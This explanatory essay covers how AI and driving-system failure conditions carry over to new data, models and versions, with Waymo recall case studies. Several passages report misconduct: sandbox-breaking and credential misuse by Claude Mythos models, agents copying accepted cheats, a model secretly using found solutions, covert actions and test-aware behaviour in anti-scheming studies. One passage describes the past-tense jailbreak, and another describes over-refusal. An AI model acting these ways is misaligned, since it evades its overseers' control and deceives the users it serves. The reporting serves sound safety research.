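Data from a different source can expose a false cause. For example, umbrellas seemed to make a pedestrian detector fail when the real cause was rain. Suppose engineers use that detector in a sunny city where people carry parasols. As before, half of the rainy inputs show an umbrella, and the detector fails on 2% of rainy inputs and 0.1% of dry ones.

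| | Rainy city | Sunny city |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with rain | 10% | 1% |
| Dry inputs with an umbrella or parasol | 1% | 10% |
| Lift of rain | 20 | 20 |
| Lift of umbrellas and parasols | 8.5 | 1.7 |

The lift of rain is unchanged, while most of the apparent effect of umbrellas disappears. A drop this large is a reason to suspect that the listed condition only accompanies the real cause, but it isn't proof, because the sunny city might differ in some other way that makes the detector less likely to fail.

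A real cause can also have a different failure rate elsewhere, because the condition covers a different mix of circumstances. The failure rate is an average over those circumstances:

P(H|C) = sum over z of P(H|C, z) × P(z|C)

where z is a more detailed circumstance, such as how heavy the snow is. If a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in light snow and 10% in heavy snow, its rate for "snow" is 2.8% in a city where a fifth of snowy inputs show heavy snow. In a city where four-fifths do, the rate is 8.2%. Engineers who recorded the two rates separately could calculate the second city's figure from its weather records, as long as nothing else that affects the detector differs.

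Sometimes a condition triggers the same failure in new data, and only how often it occurs changes. A network that relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs will probably miss untreated cases at any hospital. But an emergency department sees more untreated patients than a surgical ward does, so the absence of a drain will cause a larger share of the network's missed cases there.

For language models, a new source can mean a new institution or a new language. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement between language models and human markers depended on the model, the prompt and the institution. A university that had listed the assignments its automated marker got wrong could not assume that the list applied at another university. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 identifies language as a blind spot in the company's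 automated audit, in which one model probes another in simulated situations. Most of these sessions are in English, so the scores underweight misbehaviour that is more likely in other languages.

### What image corruptions showed

Vision researchers studied a similar question with corrupted photographs. ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark, contains pictures degraded with noise, blur, fog and other effects. Networks did much better on it after data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the training images.

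*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, 2021) tested whether those gains extended to other corruptions. The study placed each alteration in a space where similar-looking alterations lie close together, then measured how close the training alterations came to each test corruption. Networks did better on corruptions that resembled an alteration used in training. The networks were significantly less robust to new corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C.

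"Degraded image" is therefore too broad for a catalogue entry. A network that passes tests with noise and blur might still fail when the picture is warped, and training it on noise can't be relied on to help. The result also makes it less promising to deal with a heavy tail of rare conditions by grouping them into classes and training the network on one condition from each. This training will probably help mainly with closely related conditions, and how similar conditions look to people is only a rough guide to which ones those are.

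Data augmentation is still a dominant approach, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), and researchers now have corruption benchmarks for several vision tasks. The paper also found that fewer features survive noise or fog in the deeper layers, where a network represents more abstract properties of the image. If both corruptions harm the network in the same layers, one change to it might help with both. Showing that the change also helps with other corruptions would still require a test like Mintun's, with corruptions chosen to be unlike those in the benchmark.

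### Whether different models fail on the same inputs

If two models tend to fail on the same inputs, a condition that triggers failures in one is worth testing in the other. Simply counting how often the models agree is misleading, because two accurate models agree on most inputs just by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from the agreement that accuracy alone predicts:

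expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies. "Agreement" here means that both are right or both are wrong.

| Accuracy of each model | Both right by chance | Both wrong by chance | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 58% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 82% |

If two models with 90% accuracy agree on 90% of inputs, they fail together on 5% of inputs, five times the rate expected by chance, and half of each model's failures are shared with the other. Their agreement is only eight percentage points above chance. Two models with 50% accuracy that agree on 58% of inputs are also eight points above chance, but they fail together on 29% of inputs instead of the expected 25%, which is a much weaker sign of a common weakness.

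Goel and colleagues' own measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model was. They found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models only on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly, to remove the effect of accuracy. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Sharing a developer or a basic design raised this agreement, typically by 2 to 8 percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

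This measure leaves out how often the models fail on the same questions. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) measured this for five models on 500 practical calculation problems. The correlations between which problems the models got right ranged from 0.38 to 0.65, so each model also had many failures of its own.

The overlap can be much larger. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough numerical estimates, and their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83. The correlation fell to between 0.60 and 0.69 when the researchers limited the influence of very large numbers and removed the general trend with size. Unlike in Kim and colleagues' result, models from the same family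 were not clearly more alike than others.

### Hard questions or common flaws?

Models may fail on the same questions because those questions are hard for all of them. Suppose half the questions are easy, with an error rate of 1%, and half are hard, with an error rate of 19%. Two unrelated models would each be 90% accurate, but they would both fail on 1.8% of the questions, nearly twice the 1% in the table above. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reanalysed two large collections of benchmark results with and without adjusting for each question's difficulty. The adjustment considerably reduced the apparent excess similarity between models, or reversed it.

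*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reached a different result with 62 tasks. The scores of the top group of models had an average correlation of 0.90, which fell only to 0.84 after the researchers controlled for the difficulty of each question. However, they estimated difficulty from the models' average score, which would not fully capture any difficulty specific to the top models.

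This dispute matters for explaining why models resemble each other, but less for a catalogue of trigger conditions. If every model fails on questions with a certain property, every developer should test for that property, whether the models fail because they learned the same error or because the questions are difficult.

A bigger limitation is that all of these studies measure overlap on individual questions without identifying what the failed questions have in common. The average overlap can't predict the effect of a particular condition. In Vaid's experiments, nearly all agents running on one model cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, but agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The direct test is to run the second model on inputs that meet the listed condition and on matched inputs that don't.

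*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) comes closer to comparing models condition by condition. It tested 12 models on everyday problems in which a prominent detail distracts from what matters. For example, a car wash may be close enough to walk to, but the car has to get there too. After allowing for each model's ability, the hardest problems on average were those with a missing prerequisite and those where the surroundings didn't suit the plan. The weaker open models failed on largely the same problems. Claude Opus 4.7 had the most distinctive set of failures, which suggests that stronger models can fail on different problems as well as fewer. A list drawn up from a weak model may therefore be a reasonable starting point for similar models but a poor one for the strongest.

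### A common catalogue and a weaker backup

Developers gain from sharing their catalogues to the extent that their models fail under the same conditions. A shop that discovers its agent mishandles gift returns could warn other shops before they lose money, even if they use different models. The other shops would then only need to test that one condition, which takes much less work than searching for it.

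The same overlap makes a second model less useful as a safeguard. Suppose a second model checks the first model's answers, and each fails on 2% of inputs when a condition is present. If their failures are independent, both will fail on 0.04% of those inputs. If they share half of their failures, both will fail on 1%, which is 25 times as often.

This problem affects majority votes and averages across models. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, but the majority vote was correct on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In the study of numerical estimates, averaging 15 models would have reduced systematic error almost fourfold if their errors had been independent, but it gave no such improvement.

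*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of language models that forecast future events. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where k is the number of models and ρ is the correlation. For three models the result is about 1.2 (the paper gives 1.3), so the second and third opinions add very little.

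Combining models still helps in some settings. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI systems that write and test software, cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study in which mixing models produced less than half the improvement expected if the models failed independently. In that study, the choice of models mattered far more than the prompt or the programming language. Engineers can use a catalogue of triggering conditions to choose a backup model, by testing each candidate on the conditions that make the main model fail and picking one that handles them.

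Errors that models share also distort the tests when a language model judges the answers. A judge that makes the same mistake as the tested model will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rated Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have known answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. A developer who used such a judge to check whether a condition carries over could wrongly conclude that it doesn't because the judge missed the failures.

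### The next version of the same model

Developers replace language models every few months, so an entry can soon be out of date. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic weakened a sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which a model works. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios. Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%.

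The scenarios were still usable, but the old rate was about 13 times too high for the new model. To find out whether a weakened sandbox still counts as a triggering condition for Mythos 5.2, testers would also need the model's rate in an intact sandbox. Better behaviour may not be the only reason for the lower rate, because Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, and this suspicion could also have lowered the rate.

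Even the version number does not fully identify a system. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model with different safeguards. When the safeguards on the previous Fable model block a request, an older model can take over the conversation, and Anthropic found that this made behaviour slightly worse on several measures. A catalogue therefore has to give each rate for a model together with its safeguards.

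Anthropic audits each new model using a list of about 2,100 situations, most of them written by hand. An auditing agent works through the list in about 4,100 scored sessions. Some situations include a task the model can't complete without breaking out of its sandbox. In these, Mythos 5 was significantly more likely than Mythos 5.1 to attempt an escape, while Mythos 5.1 was about as likely as Claude Opus 5. Anthropic regards the scores mainly as a way to compare models, since their absolute values depend on which situations are on the list.

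A written description of a condition carries over to new models better than a recorded conversation does, because testers can recreate the condition for each version. Anthropic starts some sessions from real conversations but does this sparingly, partly because one model's transcript is unlike anything a newer model would have produced. If the new model would never have taken the first ten steps, its eleventh step is weak evidence of how it would behave on its own.

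#### Old tests and new failures

Passing an old set of tests doesn't show that a type of failure is gone. Anthropic checked the training records of its recent models for cases in which a model searched for or used credentials it should not have. In a fixed set of older training environments, every model did this in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, and Mythos 5.1 never did. Across all of Mythos 5.1's training, which included newer environments, the figure was 0.43%, including attempts the model abandoned.

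Failures can also return in later models. Anthropic's models after Claude Opus 4.7 showed no clear tendency to score a transcript higher when told that Claude had written it. The tendency reappeared in Mythos 5.1, but raised scores by only 0.1 points out of 10. Another condition has persisted across versions. In one test, the files contain the solution to a coding task, and Anthropic checks whether the model uses it without telling the user. Mythos 5.1 did so 70.1% of the time, more often than some earlier models and less often than others.

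Rerunning only the old version's failures can make a new version look much better than it is. Suppose the refund agent made mistakes on 200 of 10,000 requests. The new version handles 150 of those 200 correctly, but makes mistakes on 130 requests that the old one handled correctly. Mistakes fall by 75% on the rerun requests but by only 10% overall, from 200 to 180.

Random variation also exaggerates the apparent improvement. If the agent had a 30% chance of failing on each of those 200 requests, even the old version would get about 140 of them right on a second attempt. A fair comparison requires running both versions several times on a sample that includes successes as well as failures.

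Safety arguments for new models sometimes rest on experience with old ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the absence of severe hidden problems in earlier models as one reason to think such problems are unlikely in current ones. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The fall from 39% to 3.1% was a large change in the safe direction, and a later version could change as much in the other direction.

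### Which conditions travel best

How far a condition carries over probably depends on where the weakness comes from.

| Source of the weakness | Example | Where to expect it again |
|---|---|---|
| Physics of the sensor | Low sun dazzles a camera | Any model that uses a similar camera |
| Missing information | An agent's instructions omit what is off limits | Any model given the same instructions, though some will stop or ask |
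| Common training data or methods | A prominent detail hides a missing prerequisite | Models with similar training |
| One model's training | An attacker planted a sticker as a trigger | That model and perhaps others built from it |

The ranking is based mostly on reasoning. If glare has erased a pedestrian from an image, no network can recover the missing pixels, however its developers trained it. But there is no reason to expect a sticker planted in one network's training images to affect another network that wasn't trained on them.

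Most real conditions have more than one source. Fog removes detail from an image, but Mintun's results imply that a network performs better in fog if its training included something similar. Two models behind the same camera can therefore have very different failure rates in the same fog, and one would expect both to fail only in the thickest fog.

Missing information limits what a model can know, but models can respond to it differently. A task that is impossible inside its sandbox is impossible for every model, including later versions, but Mythos 5.1 tried to break out less often than Mythos 5 did. An entry such as "the task cannot be completed within the rules" is therefore worth testing on every new agent, though its failure rate has to be measured again each time.

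## Whether repairing listed conditions makes a system safer in use

Listing a condition is useful only if engineers can do something about it. Usually they change the system so that it handles the condition better, then check that it passes tests with the condition present. For the system to be safer, the failure rate must also fall in ordinary use, and other failures must not increase enough to cancel the gain.

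### Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, repeatedly failed to do so. The company named a cause and gave a date for the repair. Cameras on the buses kept recording afterwards, which provided a public test of whether the repair worked.

The first widely reported case was in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A driverless Waymo car came out of a side street next to a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the other side, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA opened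 an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

The school district in Austin, Texas, checked its own recordings after hearing about Atlanta. Its bus drivers had not reported any problems with Waymo, according to the district's assistant police chief in Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By 20 November the district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) describes one in which the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

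Waymo's engineers had found a cause in October, which the company explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have features that stop them from blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses. These features had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

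The triggering condition therefore required both a stopped school bus and a traffic situation in which the car seemed to be blocking a priority vehicle. The insufficiency was in the planning software, which could prioritise clearing the way over staying stopped.

Waymo installed a software correction in all its cars between 5 and 17 November. In late November, Topka (2025), writing for NHTSA in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked whether Waymo would file a recall and whether it had stopped driving at school times, as Austin had demanded. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction.

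Five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that the updates were in place. Some cars may not yet have received them, but that delay can't explain a violation on 1 December. According to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, the bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute.

In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session, and Waymo brought two cars. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports two or three more violations after the session and a total of 24 by mid-January, though Education Week (2026) gives 23. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations, opened its own inquiry on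 23 January 2026 and later added a violation from 25 March, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

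### Did the repair work?

A majority of incidents coming after the repair would not prove that it failed, because the period after the repair was much longer than the period before it. The August release reached most cars in mid-September, about nine weeks before Waymo finished the repair, and the period after the repair lasted almost a year. If cars passed buses 1.5 times a week before the repair, as in Austin, and 0.5 times a week afterwards, most incidents would still come after the repair.

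| | School weeks | Violations per week | Total violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 9 | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| After the repair | 36 | 0.5 | 18 |

In this invented example, 57% of the violations come after a repair that removed two-thirds of the problem. Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures because NHTSA's filing marks the totals as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

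The Austin school district's counts suggest a modest improvement at best in the first two months. The district recorded 19 violations in about 13 weeks up to 20 November and five in the next eight weeks. If about three of those eight weeks were holidays, the rate fell from 1.5 to one per school week, which could easily be chance. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. That would be a clearer improvement, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires somebody to notice the violation and issue one.

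A proper comparison would use the number of times a car met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for this number in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but Waymo has publicly reported only "thousands" of encounters a week across the United States (Carrier Management, 2026). If there were 5,000 encounters a week and the cars failed in two of them, the failure rate would be one in 2,500. A hundred approaches to the borrowed buses would then have had only about a 4% chance of producing even one failure, unless the testers recreated whatever made failure more likely. The session was better suited to gathering data on the buses' light patterns, which is how Waymo describes it in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

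Comparing Waymo with human drivers would require the same number. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, so Waymo accounts for a tiny share of them, but its cars are also a small share of the traffic.

### Why the violations continued

The best-supported explanation is that "passes stopped school buses" covered several weaknesses and Waymo had repaired only one. The repair dealt with cars that moved off to avoid blocking another vehicle. Austin's transport director says some cars did not stop at all, which may be a separate problem. Waymo linked 12 citations to the cause it had found, fewer than the 19 violations in Austin alone. Not every violation had led to a citation, which may explain part of the gap. NHTSA's information request lists four situations: a bus preparing to load or unload, doing so, finishing, and having its stop arm out at any time. A car could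 handle a fully extended arm and still fail while the arm was swinging out, so a catalogue would need a separate failure rate for each situation.

It is also possible that retraining failed to fix the problem, and Koopman has used the case as an example of this. The recall report gives little support for that reading, since it describes a change in the software's priorities and unspecified "enhancements" but doesn't mention retraining. Waymo may have used the light patterns from December to retrain its recognition software. Any new version would have needed time to reach the cars, so the violations in the following days don't show whether the retraining worked.

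At least one violation was partly a person's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on 12 January. The car asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The November correction was irrelevant here because the car had stopped and only moved after the assistant's answer. But the car needed to ask about a bus with flashing lights in clear daylight, so its perception system probably had a weakness too.

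Some of the later incidents could be due to more cars being on the road. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026. If each car met as many buses as before and failed as often, violations would have risen by nearly half. Better reporting is a weaker explanation, at least in Austin, because the school district had cameras on all 519 buses before the school year began and checked old recordings for earlier violations. Neither explanation accounts for why repaired cars passed buses at all.

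NHTSA's query is meant to establish what caused the later incidents, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The NTSB's recommendations may not resolve the matter either. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that companies and regulators often respond inadequately to the board's recommendations on highly automated vehicles.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had a similar experience on freeways. From early April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones more than a dozen times, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company says this could happen because a car failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard. Waymo kept its cars off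 some freeways, began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June (*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*).

The cars were involved in eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Nobody was hurt. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that one car used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were deliberately slowing the traffic. Three cars had driven into an active construction zone the day before. California's regulator banned Waymo from the state's freeways because such incursions kept recurring. The June repair had therefore not fully dealt with the condition it was meant for, even if the police slowdown counts as a new condition because it looks nothing like a construction site.

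Waymo issued two recalls on 20 November, each apparently covering its entire fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes. The other was issued because cars had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled. Officers directing traffic by hand were not previously on the list of conditions. Waymo had already fixed this second problem when it filed the recall.

### Repairs that cause other failures

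The August software release shows that a change in one part of a system can cause a failure in another. The rule about priority vehicles was old and had caused no known problems with school buses until Waymo changed the predictions the rule relied on.

In a controlled experiment reported in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell city cars from country cars. The training pictures contained two misleading clues, because city cars usually appeared against a city background and next to an object found in cities. Methods that taught a network to rely less on one clue often made it rely more on the other. A developer who had listed only the background would have seen better results on cars in unusual places and missed the increase in errors on cars next to unusual objects.

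A small side effect of a repair can cancel a large gain if the side effect affects many more inputs. Suppose the online shop retrains its refund agent on gift returns.

| | Requests | Wrong payments before | Wrong payments after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift returns | 1,000 | 30 (3%) | 5 (0.5%) |
| All other requests | 99,000 | 170 (0.17%) | 198 (0.2%) |
| Total | 100,000 | 200 | 203 |

The repair removes five-sixths of the errors on gift returns but still leaves the shop slightly worse off. The developers would miss this if they tested only gift returns. They might miss it even if they also tested other requests, because distinguishing an error rate of 0.17% from one of 0.2% takes several hundred thousand requests.

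Repairs do not always have such side effects. Gu and colleagues gave their monitor for AI agents extra training data, which improved its handling of both violations and harmless work.

### Safety training on listed prompts

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests by giving them examples. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested whether this training still works when requests are reworded in the past tense. They used another model to reword harmful requests that GPT-4o nearly always refused, so that a question about how to make something became one about how people used to make it. The share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 1% with the original wording to 88% with up to 20 past-tense attempts per request.

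Andriushchenko and Flammarion then repaired the weakness in an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by training it on past-tense examples, after which it refused nearly all such requests. The original training had therefore not generalised to the unlisted wording, but further training worked once somebody had listed it. However, the model became more likely to refuse harmless requests as the share of refusals in the training data grew.

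Researchers call this side effect over-refusal. It is easy to overlook in a test containing only harmful requests, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. In the driving experiment by Feakins and colleagues, refusing was itself hazardous because the request was to stop the car.

Training on general principles may carry over better than training on example prompts. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 to consult written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. In tests that differed from the training situations, the average rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. This result is hard to compare with the past-tense result because the models and the behaviour were different. Another possible explanation for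 the improvement is that the model recognised the tests.

### Models that suspect a test

A language model's written reasoning sometimes mentions that the situation might be a test. Schoen and colleagues changed how often o3's reasoning did so, and found that the more aware the model was of being evaluated, the less often it took covert actions. They could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the fall in covert actions to 0.4%.

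A triggering condition can include the absence of any sign of a test, which is hard for testers to create. Suppose a model behaves hazardously in 0.2% of the cases it classifies as likely tests and in 5% of all others, and that it classifies 90% of test cases but only 10% of real ones as likely tests.

- The rate in testing is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.68%.
- The rate in use is 0.1 × 0.2% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.52%.

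The test result is too low by a factor of nearly seven, and adding more test cases of the same kind wouldn't help. A repair could also appear to work only because it made the model better at recognising tests.

Models now commonly suspect that they are being evaluated. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

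A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility, and the effect on behaviour differs between models. When Anthropic reran Claude Mythos 5 from the middle of a real attack, evidence that the target was real made the model mention this fact far more often but barely changed what it did. Developers can measure the effect for each model by running the same task with and without the clues that give a test away, and by comparing test results with logs of real use, where those exist.

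### Keeping the system away from the condition

A developer can prevent a system from meeting a condition instead of changing how it behaves under that condition. Waymo did this in November 2026 by withdrawing its cars from freeways across the country. As long as that restriction lasts, none of them can enter a closed freeway lane, whatever makes them prone to doing so. Waymo had also restricted freeway driving before its June repair, and the incidents resumed some months after it lifted that earlier restriction.

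In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that on faster roads a car might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. The company had no permanent remedy, so it took a similar measure, tightening its weather limits and updating its maps. According to NHTSA, all the cars had these changes by 20 April.

Restricting when or where a system operates reduces the service it provides. Austin wanted Waymo off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, more than eight hours of each school day, and Waymo refused. Restrictions can also increase exposure to other triggering conditions. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the fleet now runs mainly on local roads and minor highways, and school buses stop on local roads.

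For an AI agent, the equivalent is to remove a tool or permission, such as the refund agent's ability to pay out more than $200 at once. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot has fewer such options, because users expect it to answer questions on nearly any subject.

### Detecting the condition at run time

A system can remain in service and switch to safer behaviour when it detects a listed condition. But in the flood recall, Waymo's software had identified the water as possibly impassable, and the car's response was still too weak. Testers therefore have to measure how often the system detects the condition and how often it then responds safely.

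Language model developers use separate classifiers for this purpose. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trained classifiers to check users' requests and the model's answers, using artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of attack prompts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and running costs by about 24%.

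These classifiers look for forbidden content as well as suspicious wording, so they can stop an attack that uses an unlisted technique. They still depend on a list of forbidden subjects, and a new kind of harm would need a new entry. Attackers can also look for weaknesses in the classifiers.

### Handing over to a person

In the incident of 12 January, the car sent the right question to a remote assistant, but the handover failed because the assistant gave a wrong answer and the car acted on it. School Bus Fleet reports that a US Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how self-driving companies use remote assistants. Neither the NTSB's preliminary report nor the recall documents state how often assistants answer correctly, so this one error can't show whether handovers make the cars safer overall.

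The design of the handover probably matters as much as the assistant's skill. A wrong "no" put children at risk, which is worse than the short delay to passing traffic that a wrong "yes" would have caused. Waymo could require a second person to confirm any "no", or keep the car stopped while its own sensors still indicated that a stop arm might be out. Either rule would sometimes make the car wait longer behind an ordinary parked bus.

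The refund agent's developers have an easier version of this choice. They could send every gift return to a clerk instead of retraining the agent. If the clerk made mistakes on 0.5% of them, the shop's wrong payments would fall from 200 a month to 175, because the agent would handle the other 99,000 requests as before. The clerk would have to handle 1,000 requests a month, and any gift return that the software failed to recognise would still go to the agent.
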